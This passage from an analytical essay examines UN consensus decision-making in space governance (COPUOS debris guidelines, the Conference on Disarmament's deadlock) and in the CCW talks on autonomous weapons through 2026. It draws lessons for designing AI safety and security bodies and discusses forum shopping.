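Members also disagreed about what to do next. In 2019 Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States proposed a working group on implementing the existing guidelines. Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Pakistan and Russia submitted a competing proposal for how a new group should work. The committee compromised on a five-year group and left its terms of reference for later. The group would consider new guidelines, share experience of applying the existing ones and help newer space nations.

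The group's work plan ended up running from 2022 to 2026, according to a Swiss statement in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*. The space news outlet Payload reported that nine states, including the United States, suggested that a future working group could draft any new guidelines. The committee thus took three years to move from one set of voluntary guidelines to a plan for discussing them.

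### Are orbits any safer?

Operators have become better at removing some kinds of hardware from orbit. The European Space Agency (ESA) reported in 2025 that about 90 per cent of rocket stages in low orbit were leaving it within the IADC's 25-year limit, and about 80 per cent within a stricter five-year limit. The US communications regulator adopted a five-year rule in 2022 and ESA adopted its own a year later, both without waiting for COPUOS to agree on one.

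Some compliance also takes no effort. A satellite in a low enough orbit will fall back within a few years because of air drag, whether or not its owner tries to follow any guidelines. Companies with thousands of satellites at similar heights also have a commercial reason to remove dead ones.

Meanwhile, the amount of debris has kept growing. In 2025 ESA counted about 40,000 tracked objects in orbit, about 11,000 of them working satellites, and estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris were larger than a centimetre. It expected debris to increase even if launches stopped, because break-ups create fragments faster than old ones fall out of orbit.

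By December 2025, more than 13,000 satellites were active, and UNIDIR cited projections of over 100,000 within about a decade. If the operators of 100,000 satellites only just met the IADC's 90 per cent disposal target, as many as 10,000 satellites would still fail to leave orbit as planned. That target looked ambitious when there were a thousand satellites, but it is too low for 100,000.

The guidelines haven't stabilised the problem they were written to address. They may still have prevented a worse outcome, but nobody can observe what the orbits would have been like without them. In *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) is more pessimistic about space governance as a whole, arguing that activity is outpacing the rules and that cooperation has declined since the original space race.

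### Disputes inside COPUOS, 2024 to 2026

COPUOS and its subcommittees normally end each session by adopting a report that summarises delegations' views and records their decisions. In April 2024 the legal subcommittee couldn't agree on one. UNOOSA's *Non paper by the Chair of the LSC of COPUOS* (2024) explains that members settled for a procedural report, which they adopted in June by a "silence procedure", under which a text passes if nobody objects before a deadline. They stated that this would not set a precedent. Both subcommittees produced ordinary reports in 2025.

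#### The technical subcommittee in February 2026

The scientific and technical subcommittee had the same problem in February 2026. According to Martinez, the United States wanted to replace the term "developing countries" with "countries in special situations". Many other members insisted on keeping the usual wording.

On the last day, delegates gave up on summarising their views and tried to agree on a procedural report. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Scientific and Technical Subcommittee*, an automatic transcript, shows that even this was hard. They first needed a disclaimer recalling the committee's mandate, and cited General Assembly resolutions from 1958 and 1959 to support it. China's delegate pointed out that nine states had voted against the 1958 resolution and asked the secretariat to confirm that the resolution still had full authority. The American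 delegation had to wait for approval from Washington. Delegates then argued over whether the report should list the titles of technical presentations, since it would leave out what governments had said.

They also disagreed about the dates of the next session. China objected to the proposed dates because they covered its Spring Festival. Russia wanted a guarantee of two full weeks, which New Zealand considered unrealistic while the UN was short of cash. The subcommittee adopted its report that evening, and Brazil's delegate called the result "a quick fix", according to the UN transcript.

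The subcommittee still got technical work done. It endorsed its working groups' reports on sustainability and on nuclear power sources in space, and annexed a team's report on lunar activities to its own report. None of the arguments over the subcommittee's report that day concerned weapons.

#### The plenary in June 2026

The full committee met in June for seven days instead of the planned eight, again because of the UN's cash shortage. Italy, which chaired the committee, had tried to shorten the report and avoid the most divisive language. On the final evening, members worked through the draft after the interpreters had left and approved the sections on procedure and decisions. They had no time for the summary of views, so the chair offered to write one himself, using wording that the legal subcommittee had accepted in April.

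The United States refused that wording, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026). China would accept it but wanted the summary to cover major disputes as well as points of agreement. Egypt regretted that the draft no longer mentioned developing countries, and South Africa agreed. Canada's delegate, who had lost track of which paragraphs members had approved, asked to see a complete text before the final decision.

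The committee ended without a report. Martinez explains that COPUOS and its subcommittees therefore had no agreed agenda or schedule for 2027, and that Italy had to seek agreement on them by October. He attributes the committee's difficulties to tension between the major space powers, rapid growth in the committee's membership and a lack of money.

The failures extended to safety work. The sustainability group couldn't agree on its next work plan. A separate expert group on tracking objects in orbit couldn't agree on recommendations for putting into practice two of the 2019 guidelines, on sharing information and checking for close approaches. Seven years after adopting these guidelines, members were still negotiating how to apply them. Martinez doesn't give a reason for the disagreement, but the military sensitivity of tracking data may have contributed.

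#### The war in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine has also affected the committee. In June 2026 Ukraine proposed a sentence about the UN affiliation of a space education centre hosted by the academy of Roscosmos, Russia's space agency. Russia refused to let the report present the sentence as the committee's view.

Russia has promoted a resolution called "Space science and technology for promoting peace". In February 2025, Ukraine asked the technical subcommittee to record the view that the draft wouldn't pass by consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. The draft went before the General Assembly's Fourth Committee that October, alongside the usual resolution on space cooperation, which Morocco had submitted as chair of COPUOS. UNOOSA's *General Assembly 80th Session* (2025) lists the Russian draft's co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Russia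 brought an updated version to Vienna in June 2026 and held consultations on it, according to UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026).

So members can bring their conflicts into a body for peaceful uses even when no one proposes discussing weapons there. In 2026, though, disputes over the form of the report and over language on development did more visible damage.

### What explains the agreements?

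COPUOS may have reached its agreements because it was separate from arms control, because its subject was technical, because nobody wants collisions, or because the guidelines were voluntary. Comparing its negotiations with one another helps distinguish these explanations.

| Negotiation | Military content | Agreed text to start from | Binding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | Declaration of 1963 | Yes | Adopted |
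| Debris guidelines, 2007 | One guideline on deliberate destruction | IADC guidelines | No | Adopted five years after the IADC's |
| Sustainability guidelines, 2019 | Several drafts left out | None of similar scope | No | 21 adopted after nine years |
| Tracking recommendations, 2026 | None explicit, but the data is sensitive | Two of the 2019 guidelines | No | Not agreed by June 2026 |

States evidently accept voluntary guidelines more easily than treaties, as COPUOS hasn't produced a treaty since 1979. But any member can still block a voluntary text, and the tracking recommendations that failed in 2026 would also have been voluntary.

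Both sets of guidelines were largely technical, so the subject alone doesn't explain why one took so much longer. The debris negotiators had the advantage of a text that engineers from the main space powers had already accepted. An AI safety body might similarly move faster if it began with test methods or incident forms that national AI institutes and companies already shared. Writing general principles for all civilian AI from scratch would be harder.

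**A shared interest in avoiding collisions** helps to explain why rivals were willing to negotiate, because a fragment can hit anyone's satellite. But agreement was harder in 2026 than in 2007, even though the shared interest should have been stronger with so many more satellites to lose. States that all want fewer collisions can still disagree about who pays and whose data everyone has to share.

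The best evidence that separation from arms control helped is that COPUOS members set aside the security-related draft guidelines and adopted the rest in 2019, while the CD has produced no treaty on space weapons. If the guidelines had depended on a weapons deal, they would probably not exist. The February 2007 agreement, reached soon after China's missile test, also supports this explanation. But separation can't explain why COPUOS did worse in 2026 than in 2007, because the division between Vienna and Geneva was the same in both years. It also wasn't necessary for the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

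The record therefore supports keeping disputes over weapons out of technical negotiations, but two committees of a single organisation could also do that. It gives less reason to expect a separate AI safety body to avoid deadlock. COPUOS deadlocked in 2026 over development and the UN's methods and money, and states on the civilian AI track already have similar disagreements about access to the technology and whether the UN should govern it at all.

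## Is the consensus rule to blame for the deadlocks?

COPUOS and the CD both decide by consensus. Since 1982 COPUOS has adopted two sets of guidelines, while the CD has produced no treaty on space weapons, so the rule can't be the whole reason security talks stall.

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) might stall because they are separate forums, which leaves their members with few other issues on which to trade concessions. Or the states that own the weapons might not want limits, and would refuse them under any voting rule. The CD's record on space weapons and the CCW's on autonomous weapons both point mainly to conflicting interests. The consensus rule still matters because it gives every state a veto, which lets a few states stop talks that the others could have begun without them.

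### Four decades on one agenda item

In 1981 governments wanted two different treaties from the CD. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on stationing weapons of any kind in space. American plans for missile defence worried Soviet leaders, because interceptors in orbit could weaken their nuclear deterrent. Western governments wanted a verifiable agreement focused on anti-satellite weapons. As Reitmann recounts, the General Assembly passed resolutions for both, and CD members then argued for three years over whether to negotiate a treaty or only discuss the subject.

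In 1985 delegates compromised on a temporary ("ad hoc") committee that would begin with general discussion. The committee lasted until 1994. Delegates proposed legal immunity for satellites, a treaty against anti-satellite weapons and confidence-building measures, but they never began negotiating. At the end they couldn't even agree that an arms race in space was coming. China, Russia and several developing countries still wanted a treaty. Some Western governments replied that nobody was developing space weapons on a significant scale and that existing law was enough.

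In 1995 members made the committee's renewal depend on agreeing on a programme of work for the whole CD, which according to Reitmann they haven't done since. A state that disliked the plan for any one of the CD's seven agenda items could therefore hold up the space committee, even if nobody objected to discussing space. Some governments also tied progress in Geneva to the arms talks between Washington and Moscow.

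This is a reason not to blame the deadlocks on separation. The CD is separate from COPUOS, but it puts several kinds of weapon on one agenda, and members lost the space committee because they linked it to the other items. Adding satellite safety to that agenda would have given every member one more item to block.

China and Russia revived the treaty idea in 2002, proposed a full draft in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Their text would ban placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there. The United States and EU members objected that it left verification to a possible later protocol. They also pointed out that it didn't ban missiles fired at satellites from the ground, which China, India, Russia and the United States have tested. China and Russia answered that the ban on force would cover such an attack, but a state could presumably still build the missiles and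 keep them ready.

A vote wouldn't have settled this. A majority of the CD might have adopted the draft, but the United States could have stayed out. China and Russia had proposed it partly because the United States had withdrawn from an earlier treaty limiting missile defence, which then collapsed, so a space weapons ban without the United States would have been of little use to them.

### Expert groups, and a code that nobody could veto

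The UN has also given space weapons to small groups of government experts, with mixed results under the same rule.

The first of the recent groups met in 2012 and 2013. Its 15 experts agreed on a report recommending voluntary measures, such as advance notice of launches and visits to launch sites. China and Russia had sponsored the group, and the United States later supported it. States have done little to carry out the report's recommendations.

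China and Russia then proposed a more ambitious group, which met in 2018 and 2019 to discuss possible elements of a treaty. Reitmann thinks consensus was within reach. But the United States feared that the draft report looked too much like a treaty, and that other states would take U.S. agreement as a sign that it was ready to negotiate from the Chinese and Russian text. The group adopted no report, and its chair published a summary on his own authority.

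A second group with the same title met in 2023 and 2024 and did reach consensus. Relations between Russia and the West were far worse by then than in 2019, so neither the rule nor the political climate explains why one group failed and the other succeeded. What each government thought it would be committing itself to probably mattered more. The second group agreed only on a report, however, and states still have no treaty.

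The European Union's proposed code of conduct for space is the best evidence that space security talks can fail without a veto. The EU suggested the code in 2008 and held consultations on drafts until 2015, outside the formal UN framework. The code was voluntary and no consensus rule applied, so in principle the EU could have opened it to whoever wanted to sign. The Obama administration announced in 2012 that it wouldn't sign, after senators objected that limits on military activity in space would harm national security. China and Russia also opposed the code, partly because the talks weren't taking place in the UN, and the EU eventually gave up.

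### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW is a framework treaty to which its parties add protocols on particular weapons. The parties began meeting informally on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party may join the group, and all parties must agree on its reports.

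In 2023 the parties asked the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group worked from a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and agreed that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept a paragraph in March and still withhold its agreement in September if it disliked something else.

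The parties' annual meetings gave the group little political direction. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegations skipped the general debate.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of the contents. The experts defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by its operator. They excluded cases in which a person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time of the attack.

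Under their recommendations, people remain responsible for using such weapons, and states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. States should limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

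That list is useful and covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the experts had agreed on no new prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was dropped from the final text. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Belgium had warned before the last session against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

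### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should happen next. 日本時事新聞 compares the several proposals they had for the expert group's next mandate with the version they adopted.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
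| Proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of unspecified legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also thought nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits, and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia said existing law already covered the weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A spokeswoman for its foreign ministry called restrictions "premature".

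Procedural disputes took up much of the week. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the EU and campaign groups, and the talks became informal on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference.

The official record doesn't identify who objected to what. The most detailed account of the closed meetings comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he reports some of the Russian objections at second hand. On his account, the text weakened in this order:

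1. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had the support of a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all its operative parts.
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol". Delegates didn't seem to know what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.
3. During the night supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
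4. At about 2 a.m. the draft told states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.
5. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed part of this. He told AFP that some countries, which he didn't name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

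The parties adopted slightly more than a plan for further discussion. The 2023 mandate was to collect elements for an instrument, and the new one is to write the instrument. The experts will also recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They must agree on that recommendation by consensus, so any state that blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block the word "binding" in 2028. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained to the Associated Press that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

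### What the 163 votes measured

Three weeks before the conference, the General Assembly's First Committee had called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted no, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

Campaigners often contrast the 163 states that voted yes in the Assembly with the two or three that held out in Geneva. The comparison is partly fair. The Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties, so even if every country outside the CCW voted yes, more than 90 of the parties must have done so too. Almost every state that mattered to the count must have known about the conference three weeks later.

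But voting for that resolution committed a government to very little, and the resolution didn't require the instrument to be binding. Fewer states supported firmer commitments. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at mid-conference, though according to Jurist the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one. The ICRC counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations, and 50, not including Britain, had called in October for a strict mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

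Even the middle figure, 98 states, would have been enough under most voting rules. Two thirds of 128 is 86, so those states could have started negotiations by a two-thirds vote if all of them were parties and the ones that were merely open voted yes. The consensus rule is therefore to blame for the missing mandate, in the narrow sense that the conference would probably have adopted one without it. This does not show that the mandate would have led to limits on American or Russian weapons.

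### The arithmetic of a veto

Consensus should be difficult to reach in large bodies. Suppose each member objects to a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then all *n* members let it through with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *n* grows.

| Body | Members | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPUOS in 1967 | 28 | 97% | 75% | 24% |
| CD | 65 | 94% | 52% | 4% |
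| COPUOS in 2026 | 110 | 90% | 33% | 0.4% |
| CCW | 128 | 88% | 28% | 0.1% |

If each party to the CCW is 99 per cent likely to accept a proposal, it still fails nearly three times out of four. For an even chance of success, each party has to be more than about 99.46 per cent likely to accept it.

The calculation is a reasonable warning to anyone designing a new body in which every member has a veto, but real objections aren't independent, because governments often act in groups. If the CCW's 128 parties always acted in ten blocs, and each bloc objected 1 per cent of the time, a proposal would survive 90 per cent of the time instead of 28 per cent.

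*p* also varies between states. If Russia and the United States each objected to binding limits on weapons 90 per cent of the time and no other state ever did, a proposal would pass 1 per cent of the time, whether the body had two members or 128.

A state that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet while another state takes the blame for blocking it. The United States had opposed a binding mandate in November, but the last objections Løvold describes were Russia's, so nobody outside the American delegation knows whether it would have blocked the text alone. But a government can also drop an objection because it doesn't want to be the only one left objecting.

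The largest departure from the model is that chairs rewrite a proposal until the objections stop. The mandate of November 2026 passed despite 128 potential vetoes because negotiators removed whatever anyone refused to accept. Counting failed proposals would miss most of the veto's effect that night.

### COPUOS as the control case

COPUOS has a better record than the CD despite having 45 more members, so the number of vetoes is probably not the main problem. At *p* = 1 per cent, the model predicts the opposite, with a proposal having a 52 per cent chance in the CD and 33 per cent in COPUOS. The major space powers sit in both bodies and have accepted texts in COPUOS that they refused in the CD under the same rule.

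COPUOS is an imperfect control because its members had an easier task. Its debris and sustainability guidelines are voluntary, while governments mostly wanted a treaty from the CD. Experts who discussed only voluntary steps on space security in 2013 also reached consensus, and COPUOS has produced no treaty on safety since 1979. Some of the apparent difference between safety and security is therefore a difference between voluntary and binding texts.

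States have adopted binding rules on weapons by consensus before, including the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and the 1995 CCW protocol against lasers designed to blind people. The laser ban was adopted before anyone had used such a weapon. Both bans covered weapons that the major powers could do without, whereas armies already expect to depend on autonomous weapons.

COPUOS failed to agree on a report in June 2026, which makes the consensus rule look worse. Under majority voting, the committee would have had a report, an agenda and dates for 2027 by the end of the evening. The losing side would have complained, but no government's security depended on the result.

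The same is true of the observers and the agenda in the CCW. For routine decisions like these, the veto probably does more harm than the underlying disagreement. A body could vote on procedure and keep consensus for the final text of an agreement. It would be hard to classify a decision to open negotiations, because supporters of a treaty would call it procedural and Russia would certainly call it substantive.

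### What the veto buys

The argument for consensus starts from the fact that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Japan's government made this argument to the UN in 2024, in a statement that 日本時事新聞 quotes. It said effective rules required the participation of the states with advanced technology, and it supported keeping the talks in the CCW. The news report adds that Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol without them might restrict Japan's forces and none of its neighbours'.

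A veto makes it safer for a powerful state to attend a meeting, because other states can't adopt anything against it there. The two main objectors have acted in line with this. Russia has said it would join a dialogue on military AI if that dialogue decided by consensus. The United States stayed away from the UN's June exchanges on military AI but sent the CCW a detailed proposal with a timetable.

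Having the major powers at the talks can bring real benefits. The blinding laser protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. Even the weak September report has some value, because the states developing autonomous weapons accepted its definition and its rule that responsibility can't pass to a machine. A stronger text by Austria and its allies would not have shown American or Russian commanders what their own governments had agreed to.

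But a state can also attend to prevent progress. Russia came to Geneva in November, helped block the adoption of an agenda and, if Løvold is right, had no authority to accept negotiations. The other parties can't easily tell whether a government needs more time or is stalling. By the time the experts report in 2028, states will have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for 14 years without deciding whether the rules should be binding.

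### What a vote could and couldn't do

A majority that negotiated without the objectors would agree on a treaty sooner, and probably a stricter one. Its members could bind their own armies and stop their companies from selling the banned weapons. The treaty might also make the weapons less acceptable, which could matter to US allies that buy American equipment.

How much a treaty loses when countries stay out depends on which countries they are. If most of the harm comes from many countries with similar capabilities, a treaty with 100 members can prevent much of it even if a few refuse to join. Autonomous weapons partly fit this description. The United States and Russia are among the leading developers, but armed drones are cheap enough for many other states to build, and a treaty could restrain those states. Members would still have to accept limits that some likely opponents had refused,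 so a government with a hostile neighbour might decide not to ratify.

For the most capable civilian models, voting without the leading developers would achieve much less. A few companies in the United States and China train those models, so rules that neither government accepted would leave most of the risk uncovered. The Second Committee's draft on AI governance already has this weakness, since it passed in November over American objections.

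Changing the decision rule would therefore help most where many states can act usefully without the objectors, and least where the objectors own the technology. Creating separate institutions for safety and security wouldn't change that. If every member of a new AI safety body had a veto, the body would depend on American and Chinese consent as much as the CCW depends on American and Russian consent. Its prospects would be better only if the American and Chinese governments cared more about reducing accidents than about avoiding binding rules, or if it started with voluntary commitments.

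## Do separate bodies invite forum shopping?

A government that expects to lose in one institution may take the issue to another whose members, mandate or rules suit it better, a practice known as forum shopping. Critics of separate safety and security bodies expect the separation to encourage it. Governments have shopped for forums on both space and AI, but they have mostly chosen among several security bodies or among several civilian ones. Merging safety with security would have left those choices open.

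### What a state gains by moving

Much of the research on forum shopping is about trade. Marc Busch's *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007) examines disputes that a government could bring either to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or under a regional agreement. Busch argues that governments consider both where they are more likely to win and where a precedent would be most useful to them later. In the 1990s the United States challenged Canada's protection of its magazines at the WTO instead of under NAFTA, their regional agreement, which exempted cultural industries. A WTO precedent could also help the United States against other countries with similar policies.

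Few UN texts are binding, but diplomats reuse agreed wording for years. A government that gets its preferred phrase into one resolution can cite it in the next negotiation, so it has a reason to care where the phrase first appears.

Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) describes a longer campaign. Rich countries had moved intellectual property from a specialised UN agency into trade talks, where they could offer market access in return for stricter patent rules. Developing countries disliked the result, so they took the subject to more sympathetic bodies that dealt with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. There they developed competing principles, which they then used to argue for changes at the WTO. A move can therefore be worthwhile even if the new forum never produces a treaty.

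In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane add that a dissatisfied group can create its own institution. Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the existing energy agency paid too little attention to renewables. Threatening to leave gives such a group influence only if it has a workable alternative.

This helps explain when moving to another forum breaks a deadlock. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only on modest limits on landmines. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they signed one in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the ban was still useful because dozens of other countries had been laying or selling mines.

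Moving an issue to another forum achieves much less if the objectors join that forum and keep their veto. It can also worsen a deadlock, because a government that dislikes a proposal can set up a rival forum or insist that the subject belongs elsewhere.

### The draft treaty on space weapons

Russia and China submitted their draft treaty on space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008, and a revised version in 2014. This hardly counts as forum shopping, because space weapons had long been on the conference's agenda and its rules let the United States block the draft.

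The choice may still have suited the sponsors. They could present themselves as the governments offering a treaty, while the CD's deadlock made it unlikely that they would soon have to negotiate difficult details such as verification. But their later behaviour suggests that they did want talks. They backed an expert group on a possible treaty in 2018, and in 2023 Russia asked the General Assembly for a working group on a binding ban. Those moves took the subject from the CD to other UN disarmament forums.

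### The European code of conduct

The European Union's failed code of conduct for space is the best example of a proposal being taken elsewhere because separate bodies handled safety and security. The code covered both. States that signed it would have tried to avoid collisions and limit debris, and would have promised not to damage or destroy space objects, with exceptions that included self-defence. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space could deal with debris but would have struggled with self-defence, and the Conference on Disarmament, which could deal with attacks, was deadlocked.

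The EU therefore wrote the text itself and held consultations in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg. In July 2015 it invited all UN members to New York to negotiate a final version. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa issued a joint statement insisting that such talks take place within the UN. Other delegations questioned the EU's authority to run a negotiation that no UN body had requested, and the meeting became another round of consultations. The chair concluded that the option with the most support was to negotiate under a mandate from the General Assembly, which the EU never obtained.

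A single UN body for space safety and security would probably not have saved the code. It would have removed the complaint about the mandate, but the United States would still have objected to limits on military activity, and several governments would still have disliked the reference to self-defence, which they thought might legitimise attacks in space. A joint body operating by consensus would have given the United States and each of those governments a veto.

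Much of the code's content later returned to the UN in two parts. In 2019, COPUOS adopted guidelines that address some of the same safety issues. A disarmament working group took up the idea of agreeing on responsible behaviour towards other countries' satellites, but the group failed.

### Rival working groups on space threats

In 2021 Britain persuaded the General Assembly to set up that group, an open-ended working group on reducing space threats. British diplomats wanted to discuss which kinds of behaviour were irresponsible instead of continuing the old argument about which weapons to ban. The group met four times in 2022 and 2023. It had to adopt its report by consensus, so the Assembly majority that created the group could not push a report through over other states' objections.

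*Developments in space security governance* (Raju) reports that Russia delayed the third session by objecting to the participation of international organisations and other non-state bodies in formal discussions. Iran, China and Venezuela also raised objections. *Star-crossed States* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Russia rejected both the chair's compromise text and the routine procedural report at the end of the final session. Meyer writes that the Russian delegate was "gleeful" about the failure, as if Russia wanted to pretend the group had never existed.

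Yet the same states had agreed on a space security text a few months earlier. In April 2023 the UN Disarmament Commission, which also decides by consensus, adopted recommendations on carrying out voluntary confidence-building measures in space. Raju takes this as evidence that states could still reach consensus on particular issues. The Commission was building on a report experts had agreed on in 2013, whereas Russia and Iran objected to the British group's whole approach.

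#### Two votes in one autumn

That October both sides went back to the General Assembly's First Committee. Breaking Defense's *UN takes ‘parallel’ paths on space security amid geopolitical rift* describes the two drafts that the committee approved.

| | British draft | Russian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Norms of responsible behaviour | Treaty against weapons and the use of force in space |
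| Meetings | Four weeks in total, 2025 to 2026 | Four weeks a year, 2024 to 2028 |
| Votes for | 166 | 122 |
| Votes against | 9 | 49 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 7 |

Russia and China voted against the British group, and the United States and its allies opposed the Russian one. Each side was trying to set up a forum on its preferred subject. The Russian draft also did not provide for companies or campaign groups to take part, so Russia would have avoided the argument it had in the previous group.

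But most states weren't forum shopping. The two drafts won 288 votes between them in an Assembly of 193 members, so at least 95 states voted for both. Many governments see no conflict between norms and a treaty. Raju reports that in the earlier group even China, which wants a treaty, accepted that voluntary measures could complement one.

Meyer had proposed separate talks for the two camps a month before the vote, because neither was going to persuade the other. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation was less enthusiastic. She told Breaking Defense that she didn't think anyone was thrilled about two simultaneous groups on such similar topics, but that dividing the topics might stop arguments about binding law from taking over the talks on norms. Her second point is the insulation argument, applied to two halves of the same security subject.

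Samson also worried that smaller and poorer countries would struggle to staff all the meetings. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, thought few governments had the resources or the will for six weeks of space talks a year in Geneva, and compared the new arrangement to getting "a second treadmill". She also warned in SpaceNews that the two groups might adopt different definitions and obligations. She thought neither could succeed without the other.

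#### The merger

Governments reduced the problem before it had fully developed. The second UN expert group on space weapons, drawn from 25 states, set out both sides' views in its consensus report of August 2024. Later that year the General Assembly replaced the two planned working groups with a single one, running from 2025 to 2028, on preventing an arms race in space "in all its aspects".

The merged group has not yet agreed on any limits. In April 2026, Ebo (2026), a senior UN disarmament official, cited its discussions as an example of "robust engagement" in *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission Informal 2026 Substantive Session*, but he was praising participation in the talks rather than any result. Still, the merger suggests that competing forums need not last when the same diplomats have to staff both. It also delayed the outcome, because the British group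 would have finished in 2026.

### Military AI and the Disarmament Commission

The Disarmament Commission normally works in three-year cycles. The cycle due to end in April 2026 covered nuclear disarmament and emerging technologies, including AI. According to the United Nations (2025), the Commission adopted a report from its emerging technologies group in 2025. Flatoff (2026), in *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections*, found no apparent American objection to the topic at that stage.

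By 2026 the American position had changed. When the session opened on 6 April, the United States refused to accept emerging technologies on the agenda and asked the Commission to drop its working group on them. It said the Commission was the wrong forum and accused the UN of seeking "centralized governance". Without an agreed agenda, delegates could hold only informal talks, mainly on the Commission's working methods. This also prevented formal discussions on nuclear issues, which the United States hadn't objected to.

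On 9 April the Russian Federation (2026) expressed "deep regret" that the Commission had no agenda. Two months later, at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI, it proposed the same Commission as a forum for the subject. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) called the Commission "ideally suited" because every state belongs to it and it specialises in disarmament.

Just Security suggests the proposal was mischievous, because Russia knew the United States was likely to oppose it. That seems right, although the idea wasn't absurd, since the Commission had agreed on its space report only three years earlier and had already spent time on emerging technologies. But Russia could propose it without much risk of having to follow through. If the Americans objected again, they would take the blame, and if they gave in, Russia would have a veto.

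The rest of the working paper makes the strategy clearer. Russia described the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons as the "optimal platform" for substantive work on military AI. That group also needs consensus. Russia rejected the forums it would find harder to control or easier to do without:

- a new open-ended working group, which it said the UN couldn't afford;
- the CD, where a new agenda item would add to the existing deadlock;
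- the REAIM summits, to which their organisers hadn't invited it.

Each objection has some merit, since the UN is short of cash and the CD is deadlocked. But acting on them together would leave military AI with two forums, both of which Russia could block.

Russia also wanted to narrow what delegates discussed there. It called concepts such as reliability and traceability subjective and non-legal, and considered it inappropriate to bring them in as ways to prevent malfunctions. Yet in the same paper it recommends making systems more reliable as one way for people to keep control of them. Russia seems to accept such engineering measures but to oppose a discussion that might turn them into an international standard.

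The United States has used forum arguments differently. Its objection extends beyond the Commission to global bodies in general. In a statement on military AI published by the UN disarmament office, it called efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive. It has stayed closer to smaller or less formal arrangements, and Just Security notes that it hasn't rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role. Combining the UN's civilian and military tracks would not meet this objection and would probably strengthen it.

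### The November vote on AI governance

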